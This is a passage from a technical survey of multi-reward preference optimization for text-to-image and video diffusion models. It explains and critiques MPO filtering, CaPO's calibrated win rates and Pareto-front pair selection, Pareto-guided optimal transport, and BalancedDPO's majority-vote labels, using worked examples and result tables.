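Xu, Huang and colleagues tested two stricter versions of the filter on CogVideoX-5B. One required the winner to match or beat the loser on all 20 video sub-attributes, and the other on every yes/no question. To keep about 5,000 pairs each time, the team had to lower the minimum gap in total score from 0.6 to 0.5 for sub-attributes and 0.4 for questions. The overall score fell from 4.573 with attributes to 4.539 with sub-attributes and 4.514 with questions. The strictest filter did no better than ordinary DPO, which scored 4.515, probably because its winners were only slightly better overall and so gave a weaker training signal.

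### Scoring errors that pass the filter

The filter uses VisionReward's scores, which contain errors. Suppose there are five independent attributes with no ties, and the scorer identifies the better image on each attribute 80% of the time. When one image appears to win on all five, the probability that all five results are correct is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Most of the other pairs that pass the filter would be conflicting pairs, where each image is better on some attributes but scoring errors make one appear to win on all of them.

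The filter is much better at removing labels that are wrong on every attribute. In the same example, all five results would be wrong in only about one surviving pair in 3,000. The errors also have to be independent for this to work. If the scorer rates attractive images too highly on several attributes at once, one image in a conflicting pair can easily appear to win on every attribute. Requiring several scorers to agree, as Semi-DPO does, has the same weakness if the scorers share a bias.

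Real attributes are correlated, so the true share of disguised conflicts is probably lower than in this example. But two images from the same model are often hard to tell apart. In a test on 500 pairs of SDXL images, VisionReward's total score matched people's choices 59.5% of the time, excluding pairs that people rated as ties. PickScore reached 57.6%, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance. MPO's training pairs also come from SDXL, but they are probably easier to judge, since one image has to match or beat the other on every attribute.

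## Win rates and Pareto fronts: CaPO

MPO tests one pair of images at a time and gives each surviving pair a win-or-lose label. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, by Kyungmin Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind, KAIST and elsewhere (CVPR 2025), introduces Calibrated Preference Optimization, or CaPO. CaPO compares all the candidates for a prompt at once and also uses the size of the gaps between them. It needs no human labels, because automatic scorers score images that the base model made.

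### From raw scores to win rates

CaPO first replaces each raw score with a win rate. If the base model made $N$ images for prompt $c$, and a scorer gives image $x_i$ the raw score $R(x_i,c)$, the calibrated reward is

$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i,c)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(R(x_i,c)-R(x_j,c)\big)$$

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that $x_i$ beats one of the other images. The average estimates how often $x_i$ would beat a random image from the base model.

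Suppose the base model made images A and B from the running example and two weaker images, D and E. The table shows each raw score, followed by its win rate.

| Image | Alignment | Aesthetics | Detail | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 → 0.85 | 5 → 0.26 | 6 → 0.63 | 0.58 |
| B | 6 → 0.37 | 9 → 0.97 | 7 → 0.85 | 0.73 |
| D | 7 → 0.63 | 5 → 0.26 | 5 → 0.37 | 0.42 |
| E | 5 → 0.15 | 6 → 0.50 | 4 → 0.15 | 0.26 |

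On alignment, A leads B by 2 points, D by 1 and E by 3. The logistic function turns these leads into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.85.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average exactly 0.5 over the group for every scorer, so no scorer can dominate just because its numbers are large. If the alignment scores ran to 100 instead of 10, A's average would rise to 0.63 and B's would fall to 0.72. B would still be ahead, but the same change reversed the label when the raw scores were summed.

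Win rates still depend partly on the scale of the raw scores. A scorer whose raw scores barely differ produces win rates close to 0.5 and has little effect on the average. The formula suits scorers trained with the Bradley–Terry model, because their score gaps already correspond to probabilities. VQAScore was not trained that way, so Lee and colleagues convert its scores $s$ with $s_i^\alpha/(s_i^\alpha+s_j^\alpha)$ instead and set $\alpha$ to 1. An image with a VQAScore of 0.9 then beats one with 0.6 only 60% of the time. A larger $\alpha$ would give alignment more influence, so choosing $\alpha$ implicitly weights alignment against the other attributes.

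*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, also rewards images with their win rates within a group. It ignores the size of score gaps, on the grounds that normalizing scores can inflate tiny differences. CaPO's win rates keep some of that information, since a lead of 3 points raises the win rate more than a lead of 1.

### Drawing pairs from the best and worst fronts

CaPO then identifies the best and worst compromises among the candidates. The upper Pareto front contains every image not dominated by another candidate, and the lower front contains every image that doesn't dominate any other candidate. Lee and colleagues use the same loose definition of dominance as VisionReward.

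The selection for one prompt works as follows:

1. Compare every two candidates on all the scorers.
2. Put each image that no other image dominates on the upper front.
3. Reverse the sign of every score and repeat the search, which gives the lower front.
4. Remove duplicates, meaning images that appear on both fronts.
5. Draw a winner from the upper front and a loser from the lower one.

In the example, A dominates D and B dominates E. No other image dominates another, so A and B form the upper front, and D and E form the lower one. Both A and B can be winners, so CaPO doesn't need to rank them against each other.

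Of the four possible pairs, A over D and B over E would also pass MPO's filter. The other two, A over E and B over D, are conflicting pairs, since E is more attractive than A and D follows the prompt better than B. CaPO can therefore train on a pair whose winner is worse on some attribute.

The fronts also depend on which images are in the group. If the model had also made image C from the previous section (8 on alignment, 9 on aesthetics and 7 on detail), C would dominate all the others and be the only possible winner. A and B would then be on neither front, because C dominates them and each dominates a weaker image.

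Calibration has no effect on the fronts. Within a group, a higher raw score always means a higher win rate, so raw scores and win rates put the images in the same order. But the win rates matter in the next step.

### Fitting the size of the gap

For each pair, CaPO averages the win rates over the scorers and subtracts the loser's average from the winner's. This difference, $\Delta$, is the training target. Let $h$ be the logit in the Diffusion-DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards. The table compares CaPO with DPO and with IPO (identity preference optimization), an earlier method that uses a squared error.

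| Method | Loss for one pair | Loss is lowest when |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(h)$ | $h$ grows without limit |
| IPO | $(1-h)^2$ | $h=1$ |
| CaPO | $(\Delta-h)^2$ | $h=\Delta$ |

In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.47 for B over E and 0.16 for A over D. At the start of training, $h$ is zero for both pairs. DPO's gradient with respect to $h$ is then the same for both, while CaPO's is about three times as large for B over E. CaPO stops raising $h$ once it reaches $\Delta$, and lowers it if it goes further.

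When two images are nearly equal, say with $\Delta = 0.01$, CaPO's target is almost no change. A scoring error that turned 0.01 into −0.01 would hardly matter, whereas under DPO it would reverse the label. If training on other pairs has already made the model strongly favour one of the two images, CaPO moves it back towards treating them equally.

The target can also be negative, because an image can be on the upper front due to one very high score and still have a lower average than the image drawn as the loser. CaPO then trains the model towards the image labelled as the loser, while DPO would follow the label. Because $\Delta$ is an average over scorers, it can also be near zero when two images have large and opposite strengths, and the model then learns nothing about either strength.

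### Weighting the noise levels

Training takes each pair at a random noise level. Lee and colleagues multiply the noise-prediction errors at timestep $t$ by

$$w_t=\sigma(b-\lambda_t),\qquad \lambda_t=\log\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and $b$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The weight is close to 1 for very noisy images and approaches 0 for nearly clean ones. With $b=1.5$, the value for SDXL, it is one half when $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.82. Since layout forms in the noisy steps and fine detail later, this weighting probably makes training concentrate more on layout.

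### Results on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

The team took 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection, and generated 16 images per prompt with each model it planned to tune. It scored the images with MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for alignment and VILA for aesthetics. None of these scorers measures detail separately.

The team also tried two alternatives to choosing pairs from the fronts, each with DPO, IPO and CaPO. One added up the three win rates with equal weights and paired the images with the highest and lowest totals. The other, called a model soup, tuned a separate model on each scorer and merged the three models' parameters. The table gives the average scores of SDXL's images after tuning. It leaves out the soups.

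| Loss | Pair selection | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | – | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| DPO | Sum | 11.48 | 0.829 | 6.193 |
| DPO | Fronts | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 |
| IPO | Sum | 11.49 | 0.828 | 6.111 |
| IPO | Fronts | 11.52 | 0.830 | 6.238 |
| CaPO | Sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| CaPO | Fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Fronts did better than the sum with every loss and on every scorer. The same was true on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, except on VQAScore with DPO, where the difference was 0.001. The soup came closer to the fronts on that model, and with the CaPO loss its MPS score was slightly higher than theirs (13.60 against 13.58).

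With pairs still chosen by the sum, replacing the DPO loss with CaPO's raised SDXL's scores about as much as switching from the sum to Pareto fronts did under DPO. IPO, which also uses a squared error but with a fixed target, did no better than DPO, so the benefit seems to come from varying the target with the gap and not from the squared error alone.

Tests with a single scorer, where there are no fronts to choose from, support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL on VILA alone and measured how often its images beat the original model's. The model tuned with DPO won 81.8% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 46.4% on alignment, while the one tuned with CaPO won 83.1% and 49.6%. CaPO therefore improved aesthetics slightly more and reduced alignment less.

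The value of the win rates themselves is less clear. The sum in these experiments already used calibrated scores, and the paper reports no run that fitted raw or normalized score gaps instead. The results therefore support using front selection and the regression loss together with calibration, but they do not show that calibration was necessary.

The noise weighting also had a large effect. With the full method, SDXL's win rate on VILA was 70.8% when all noise levels had equal weight and 79.2% with the best $b$. Choosing pairs from Pareto fronts instead of by the sum raised the win rate half as much, from 75.0% to 79.2%. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the weighting raised the VILA win rate from 55.7% to 69.3%, but the best $b$ was −1.0, so developers have to tune it for each model. DPO and IPO used the same weighting, which keeps the comparison between losses fair.

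The same scorers were used to choose the training pairs and evaluate the results, so benchmarks that use other measures are more informative. CaPO improved most results on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which test objects, colours, shapes and positions.

| Measure | SDXL | SDXL with CaPO | SD3 Medium | SD3 Medium with CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
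| GenEval, position | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.592 | 0.646 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.572 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.221 | 0.230 |

RankDPO scored slightly higher on GenEval with both models, but it had images from four generators, while CaPO used only the model's own.

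The improvement was much smaller in human judgments than in the scorers' ratings. In the team's user study, five raters judged each of 200 pairs, and 54.5% of their answers favoured CaPO's images over the original SDXL's. The figure was 53.5% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It was 52.0% against SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic's human labels, and a result that close to 50% could easily be chance with 1,000 answers.

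### The same selection in reinforcement learning

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the two fronts to train AnyText, a model that generates images containing written words. For each prompt, the model generated 16 images, and three scorers measured the correctness of the words, the match to the prompt and the attractiveness of the image. Only images on the two fronts influenced the update.

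Compared with reinforcement learning on an equally weighted sum, using the fronts raised the share of English text lines that were entirely correct from 72.5% to 73.8%. The CLIP score rose slightly and the aesthetic score fell slightly. Adding a schedule that moved from easy prompts to hard ones raised this share to 76.5%, so the schedule contributed about twice as much as the fronts.

### Win rates depend on the other images

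A calibrated reward of 0.5 means an image is about average for this model and this prompt. If all 16 candidates put the cube in the wrong place, the least bad one still gets a high win rate. CaPO cannot distinguish this case from one in which all 16 are good.

The other candidates can change which of two images has the higher average. With D and E in the group, B is ahead of A by 0.73 to 0.58. Suppose D and E were replaced by two images that each score 7 on alignment and 1 on aesthetics and detail. A would beat them on all three attributes. B would usually lose to them on alignment, and its larger leads on aesthetics and detail would add little to its average. A would then be ahead of B by 0.73 to 0.71.

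Chang and colleagues found a related problem when a vision-language model compares images two at a time. In one group of four images, adding the fourth changed which of the other three won the most comparisons. Before counting wins, they therefore drop any image if another image beats it and everything it beats. They prove that adding such an image cannot change the winner, as long as the model's answers about the other pairs stay the same.

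### Too many attributes for the fronts

Dominance becomes rarer as attributes are added, so a larger share of candidates is on the upper front. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) measured this on artificial optimization problems. Among ten random solutions, about 30% were on the upper front with two objectives, 50% with three and more than 90% with six. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) warns that choosing by dominance then becomes little better than choosing at random.

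CaPO's experiments used three scorers and 16 images per prompt. If the scorers were independent, an average of 6.5 images would be on the upper front and 6.5 on the lower one. MPS and VILA are correlated, which probably makes the real fronts smaller. With the five attributes of VisionReward's image checklist, or the nine it uses for video, many images would be on both fronts, and removing them would leave few candidates for training.

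The selection also discards everything between the fronts, and each update uses only two images. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, which introduced Diffusion LAIR, criticizes CaPO for both.

### Prompts with different attainable scores

A good image for one prompt may score lower than a mediocre image for another, because some prompts are harder or suit a scorer less well. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed from prompt to prompt. They argue that if training uses the same target scores for every prompt, images for some prompts can reach them only through reward hacking, which means raising the score while the image gets worse.

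CaPO avoids part of this problem because it compares images only within a prompt. Ba and colleagues go further by giving each prompt its own target. Before training, the model makes 50 images per prompt, and the upper front of their scores shows what is attainable. Training then moves new images' scores towards that front.

Optimal transport decides which image should move towards which point on the front. It finds the assignment with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between two lists of scores. Suppose A and B form the front, and two new images score (5, 4, 5) and (4, 5, 4) on alignment, aesthetics and detail. The costs are:

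| New image | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 5) | 11 | 30 |
| (4, 5, 4) | 20 | 29 |

Both images are closer to A. But if each point on the front must receive one image, the plan with the smallest total distance sends the first to A and the second to B. The total is 40, compared with 50 for the reverse assignment. B therefore remains a target, so the model does not learn only A's balance of attributes. In practice the plan can split an image between several points. The distances also depend on the scale of the scores, so that problem returns here.

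The method trains directly on scores, without preference pairs. It sends the scorers' gradients back into the image model, so the scorers must be differentiable. Ba and colleagues began with four scorers: CLIP, HPS, and two they had developed earlier, ICT and HP. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checked for reward hacking. It removed HPS after 200 steps because the images had become oversaturated, and CLIP after 600 because they had lost detail. Each time, training went back to an earlier checkpoint. When only ICT and HP were left, training switched from the fixed fronts to targets taken from better images generated during training.

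The team counted how often the tuned model's image beat the original's on several scorers at once. It won on both ICT and HP for 48.0% of prompts, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative, which trained on HP alone. On all four scorers, the figures were 17.1% and 13.7%. The tuned model's images won only 43.6% of comparisons on CLIP, so alignment as CLIP measures it worsened more often than it improved. Ten annotators preferred the method's images to the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo's in 76.3% of comparisons and to those of the model trained on HP alone in 61.3%.

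Separate targets for each prompt explain only part of this. With the fixed fronts and all four scorers, the tuned image won on every scorer for 7.4% of prompts. Letting GPT-4o remove scorers raised that share to 14.9%, and taking new targets during training raised it to 17.1%. Dropping the two unreliable scorers made the largest difference, even though the measure still included them.

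## Majority vote among scorers: BalancedDPO

CaPO's win rates still depend on how far apart two images score, while a majority vote ignores that distance. Each scorer counts as one vote for the image it scores higher, and the image with more votes becomes the winner. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026) builds a training method on this rule.

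### From four scores to one label

BalancedDPO takes its image pairs from Pick-a-Pic but replaces the human labels. Four scorers rate both images: HPS, PickScore, the CLIP score and an aesthetic predictor. If $r_k$ is the score from scorer $k$, its vote on images $x^1$ and $x^2$ is

$$s_k=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } r_k(x^1,c)\ge r_k(x^2,c)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the label is the sign of the total:

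$$s=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_k s_k\Big)$$

A label of +1 makes $x^1$ the winner, and −1 makes $x^2$ the winner. Training then uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, except that a copy of the current model replaces the reference model every 100 steps. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps with 128 pairs per step.

In the cube-and-sphere pair, B wins by two votes to one because it leads on aesthetics and detail. The size of each lead makes no difference. If B had no cube and its alignment score fell from 6 to 1, B would still win the vote, although A would have the higher equally weighted average, 6.33 to 5.67.

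In return, the vote isn't affected by differences in the scorers' scales, which act as hidden weights in a raw sum. But the choice of scorers still weights the attributes. HPS and PickScore both predict overall preference, so overall preference gets two votes, while alignment and aesthetics get one each and detail gets none. Pham and colleagues regard the CLIP score and aesthetic predictors as only indirect proxies for human preference, yet each counts as much here as PickScore.

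Tamboli and colleagues note that developers could give the scorers unequal votes, with $s=\text{sign}(\sum_k w_k s_k)$, but they test only equal ones. In a vote, unlike in a sum, the weights matter only in determining which groups of scorers can outvote the rest. If AGFSync's weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 were votes, CLIP would decide every pair because its weight is larger than the other two combined.

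Voting can also correct errors, as long as the scorers make different ones. If the four scorers made independent errors at the rates measured on the HPDv3 test set, at least three would agree on about 65% of pairs, and that majority would be right on 73% of those. The real gain is probably smaller because all four build on CLIP, as Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Follow-Your-Preference*.

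### Two votes to two

Four scorers can tie, and would do so on 37.5% of pairs if each vote were an independent coin toss. The paper gives no separate rule for ties. Its formula gives a tied pair a label of 0, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does, and the pair has no effect on training. But the paper also says that the label is −1 whenever the majority does not prefer $x^1$, which would make $x^2$ the winner of every tie.

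Tied pairs drop out of the training data under the formula, but under the wording they get their labels from the order in which the dataset stores the two images. Labeling by storage order adds noise to the pairs on which the scorers disagree most.

Another option is to keep the pair and use one half as the target, as PickScore's training did. Training then corrects the model if it has started to favour one of the two images. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that tied pairs keep a model closer to its reference model even under the ordinary DPO loss.

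An odd number of votes prevents ties unless a voter can abstain. *LIVS* (2025) applied a majority vote to human judgments of generated images of public spaces. Annotators compared each pair on three criteria, such as safety and inclusivity, and the image favored on two of them was labeled as preferred. They could also answer "neutral", so a pair could still tie with one vote for each image and one neutral answer. *LIVS* acknowledges that the majority label hides disagreement between the criteria.

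### Whether conflicting losses cancel

One alternative to voting is to compute a separate DPO loss for each scorer's preferred image and add up the losses. Tamboli and colleagues argue that this stalls training, because when two scorers disagree, their gradients point in opposite directions and cancel.

The argument is easier to check if the sum is written as a single loss. Let $h$ be the model's logit for $x^1$ over $x^2$, and let $v$ be the share of scorers that prefer $x^1$. The average of the separate losses is

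$$\mathcal{L}=-v\log\sigma(h)-(1-v)\log\sigma(-h)$$

This is the DPO loss with the vote share as a soft label, meaning a target between 0 and 1 instead of a definite winner. If the scorers have different weights, $v$ is the weighted share. The derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dh}=\sigma(h)-v$$

which is zero when $h=\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$. At three votes to one, the best logit is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A majority label sets $v$ to 1 for the same pair, so the derivative never reaches zero and the loss keeps pushing the logit up. The table compares the two methods. The "initial push" is the size of the derivative when the trained model and the reference model are still identical.

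| Votes | Best logit, summed losses | Initial push, summed losses | Best logit, majority label | Initial push, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | No limit | 0.50 | No limit | 0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.25 | No limit | 0.50 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | None (label is 0) | 0 |

The summed losses therefore cancel fully at the start only when the vote is tied, and the majority formula gives no update in that case either. When the vote is three to one, the model still moves towards the majority's choice, but half as strongly.

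The paper's gradient formula overstates the problem because it multiplies both sides of a conflict by the same factor. In the correct derivative, the factor depends on which image the scorer prefers. If the model has a logit of 1.5 on a tied pair, the summed loss pushes the logit back towards zero with a strength of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

The lack of a limit probably matters less in BalancedDPO than in theory. The whole run uses 256,000 pairs, less than half of Pick-a-Pic's first release, so few pairs come up more than once. Each reference update also resets every logit to zero. The main practical difference is that soft labels initially give a unanimous pair twice the influence of a three-to-one pair, while majority labels give both the same influence.

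Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, tested soft labels from vote counts on language models. Their target for an answer with $v_1$ votes against $v_2$ is

$$\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}$$

where $c$ is a constant that moves small vote counts towards one half. With $c=1$, four votes to none gives a target of 0.83 instead of 1, so even a unanimous pair has a finite best logit, about 1.61.

They trained on Reddit comments and measured how often the tuned model's answers beat those it gave before preference training. For LLaMA 7B, the win rate was 42.1% with ordinary DPO and 51.8% with vote-based targets. A variant that softened every label by the same amount reached 48.4%, so most of the gain came from avoiding hard labels rather than from the vote counts. For the smaller Pythia 2.8B, vote-based targets beat DPO by only half a point. Reddit voters also judge the same thing, whereas a CLIP score and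 an aesthetic score measure different attributes.

### Majorities that form a circle

Tamboli and colleagues also appeal to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many preferences into one decision. They point out that their rule selects the majority's choice in each pair and that no third image can affect the result. Both claims are correct for a single pair, and CaPO's win rates lack the second property. But the labels for several pairs may not fit together. Consider three images:

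| Image | Alignment | Aesthetics | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| G | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| H | 5 | 7 | 9 |

F beats G on alignment and detail, G beats H on alignment and aesthetics, and H beats F on aesthetics and detail. Each result is two to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. An equally weighted sum of the scores gives each image 21 points, so they tie, which avoids the cycle.

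DPO cannot satisfy all three labels. Each logit is a difference between two implicit rewards, so the three logits around the circle must add up to zero, and the total loss is lowest when all three are zero. Voting removed the conflict within each pair, but the labels of different pairs now conflict with each other, and their updates cancel as well.

With four scorers, a circle of three images is impossible if tied pairs drop out. Each link in the circle needs at least three votes, or nine in total. Each scorer ranks the images, so it can vote for at most two of the three links, and four scorers supply at most eight votes. Four images can form a circle, because each link still gets three votes if each scorer votes against a different one. Giving every tie to $x^2$ would make circles of three possible again.

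Such circles should also be rare in Pick-a-Pic itself, because users seldom compared every pair among three images. The problem is more serious for a developer who generates several candidates per prompt and lets scorers vote on every pair.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for preferences that form a cycle. It treats training as a game in which a model does well if its images are often preferred to a rival model's. In the example, no rival can win more often than it loses against a model that makes F, G and H equally often, as in rock-paper-scissors. In practice, the method still trains on pairs with a logistic loss like DPO's.

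### The vote compared with sums of scores

Tamboli and colleagues compared aggregation rules by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on several sets of labels. Each model made five images per test prompt, and the team kept the highest score from each scorer. The table shows how often the tuned model's best score beat the original model's on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Source of training labels | HPS (%) | CLIP (%) | PickScore (%) | Aesthetic (%) |
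|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.90 | 49.49 | 56.90 | 14.48 |
| CLIP | 11.45 | 57.91 | 58.92 | 63.30 |
| PickScore | 80.47 | 58.25 | 43.77 | 47.81 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 52.19 | 26.94 | 56.23 | 57.58 |
| One scorer at random in each step | 83.83 | 56.22 | 49.15 | 38.04 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.70 | 31.65 | 53.54 | 53.54 |
| Sum of normalized scores | 84.28 | 42.54 | 60.29 | 62.23 |
| Majority vote | 85.19 | 78.45 | 64.31 | 69.36 |

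The majority vote did best on every scorer except HPS, where the model trained on HPS labels did better. Choosing a scorer at random gives the same average update as summing the losses, but with more noise, so it is the closest test of the cancellation argument. Random choice came close to the vote on HPS but was far behind on the other three scorers. This supports voting in practice, even though the theoretical argument for it is weak.

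Normalizing the scores closed most of the gap between the raw sum and the vote, except on CLIP. The CLIP result is odd because the normalized model beat Diffusion-DPO on 60.49% of prompts, and Diffusion-DPO beat the original model on 57.24%, yet the normalized model beat the original on only 42.54%. The normalized model may have had a different test set, since the percentages in every other row match a test on 297 prompts and its percentages do not. With 297 prompts, sampling error alone is up to about 6 points either way.

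The specialized models are also surprisingly weak on the metrics they were trained for. The model trained on CLIP labels had a CLIP win rate of 57.91%, about 20 points below that of the model trained on the majority vote, and the model trained on PickScore labels lost to the original model on PickScore. Tamboli and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these results vary.

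BalancedDPO's way of measuring wins makes it harder to judge whether the model is balanced, because the image with the best CLIP score can be different from the one with the best aesthetic score. A model that makes some faithful but dull images and some attractive but wrong ones could do well on both scores without making any image that is good on both.

High win rates can also correspond to small changes in the scores. BalancedDPO won 64% of the comparisons on PickScore, but the average PickScore rose only from 0.1897 to 0.1899. The average HPS rose from 0.2708 to 0.2745, an increase of about 0.28 of the standard deviation among the original model's images.

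### What the reference updates contribute

BalancedDPO changes both the labels and the reference model. The team also tested each change separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again measuring wins against the original model.

| Majority vote | Reference updates | HPS (%) | CLIP (%) | PickScore (%) | Aesthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (Diffusion-DPO) | No | 70.71 | 57.24 | 56.23 | 52.86 |
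| Yes | No | 62.96 | 60.94 | 47.14 | 53.87 |
| No | Yes | 82.49 | 62.29 | 46.13 | 43.43 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.19 | 78.45 | 64.31 | 69.36 |

With a fixed reference model, the vote did worse than Diffusion-DPO on HPS and PickScore and only slightly better on CLIP and aesthetics, so the vote alone does not explain BalancedDPO's gains. Updating the reference model without the vote improved results on HPS and CLIP but worsened them on PickScore and aesthetics. Each change lowered the PickScore win rate by 9 or 10 points when used alone, but using both raised it by 8.

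Tamboli and colleagues suggest that frequent updates make a model overfit when the labels come from one source, whereas a vote among scorers keeps it from moving too far towards any one of them. The table is consistent with this explanation, but one run of each version is weak evidence for such a strong interaction.

The updates also let the model move further from the original. Ordinary DPO limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but BalancedDPO limits only how far it moves from a copy at most 100 steps old. Even a soft label with a best logit of 1.10 would not limit the total change, since training could approach that logit again after each update.

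Hu and colleagues use a loss that compares the model partly with its previous version, for stability, and partly with the original reference model, to reduce reward hacking. A single setting controls the balance.

### Results on other models

The next table shows win rates against the original model for three other models. PartiPrompts is a public collection of about 1,600 test prompts.

| Model and test prompts | Method | HPS (%) | CLIP (%) | PickScore (%) | Aesthetic (%) |
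|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-DPO | 57.3 | 47.7 | 50.7 | 45.7 |
| | BalancedDPO | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 65.3 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-DPO | 78 | 59 | 45 | 21 |
| | BalancedDPO | 98 | 88 | 62 | 44 |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | Diffusion-DPO | 76 | 58 | 52 | 26 |
| | BalancedDPO | 96 | 94 | 76 | 66 |
| SDXL, HPD | Diffusion-DPO | 78 | 55 | 38 | 14 |
| | BalancedDPO | 97 | 78 | 50 | 42 |
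| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PartiPrompts | Diffusion-DPO | 55.4 | 52.1 | 49.9 | 44.3 |
| | BalancedDPO | 62.2 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 58.1 |

BalancedDPO did better than Diffusion-DPO in every column. On SDXL, however, it scored lower than the original model on aesthetics for two of the three sets of prompts. A majority vote allows this because the other three scorers can outvote the aesthetic predictor on any pair.

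BalancedDPO beat Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics in 81% of head-to-head comparisons on SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, but mainly because the Diffusion-DPO model was so much worse than the original. That decline is unusual. When the VisionReward team trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's human labels, the model's aesthetic score rose slightly, so the Diffusion-DPO model in this comparison may be a weak baseline.

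### Judging a model by the scorers that labelled its data

The evaluation is circular because the four scorers that labelled BalancedDPO's training pairs also produced every win rate in these tables. If a scorer gives higher scores to saturated colours, it labels the more saturated image as the winner, training makes the model's images more saturated, and the same scorer then records an improvement. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO also favours BalancedDPO, because Diffusion-DPO was trained on people's choices and not on these scorers' labels.

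Shen and colleagues show how misleading this can be in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. For each prompt, a model made 16 candidates, one of nine scorers picked the best and worst, and they used DPO to train on that pair. GPT-4, which had not labelled any data, then rated the results of each version.

Training the inpainting model BrushNet on PickScore labels gave the highest GPT-4 rating on the main benchmark, 82.7 compared with 79.4 before training, but lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32. Someone who looked only at HPSv2 would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

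Using a scorer from outside the labelling process may not solve the problem. When the team trained on larger amounts of HPSv2-labelled data, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor kept rising, while GPT-4's ratings fell in the later stages. BalancedDPO uses three of these four scorers as voters. The fourth, ImageReward, is not a voter and doesn't use CLIP, but its scores still rose as GPT-4's ratings fell.

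The same experiments give some support for combining scorers. HPSv2 tended to favour bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore favoured dim, simple and muted ones, so their biases can partly offset each other. Labels based on all nine scorers' average ranking came first or second in three of the four GPT-4 evaluations. An average ranking cannot produce circular preferences, but, like CaPO's win rates, it depends on which other candidates are in the group.

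Tests that check specific facts about an image, such as GenEval and T2I-CompBench, are less prone to circularity. But they do not measure beauty, so they cover only part of what BalancedDPO is meant to improve.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) labelled its training data with a program that reads text in images, and used GenEval and two other scorers, HPSv3 and UniReward, for evaluation. A person also judged text accuracy and visual quality separately, but that person was one of the paper's authors, so this check is less independent than it could be.

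Evaluation by people outside the project avoids the circularity most directly, and the LIVS project took this approach. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports that 35,510 human comparisons were used to tune SDXL and residents then made 2,100 new comparisons to evaluate the result. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), preferences shifted more towards the tuned model on comfort and invitingness, which had more training annotations, while residents more often answered "neutral" on inclusivity and diversity. Tamboli and colleagues report no human evaluation and no results on benchmarks such as GenEval, so their experiments show that BalancedDPO raises the four scores but not whether people prefer its images.

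## Treating disagreement as label noise: Semi-DPO

BalancedDPO replaces the human label with a vote among scorers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, instead use scorers to decide which human labels to trust, because an overall label can misdirect training on individual attributes. Their method, Semi-DPO, first trains on the pairs where five scorers all agree with the person's choice, then uses the trained model to relabel the other pairs.

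### How one label misdirects training

If an overall choice reflects a weighted sum of attribute rewards, the gap between winner and loser is

$$r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta r_k,\qquad \Delta r_k=r_k(x^w,c)-r_k(x^l,c)$$

The sum can be positive even if some of its terms are negative. With equal weights, image B wins the cube-and-sphere pair by 1 point, although it is 2 points worse on alignment.

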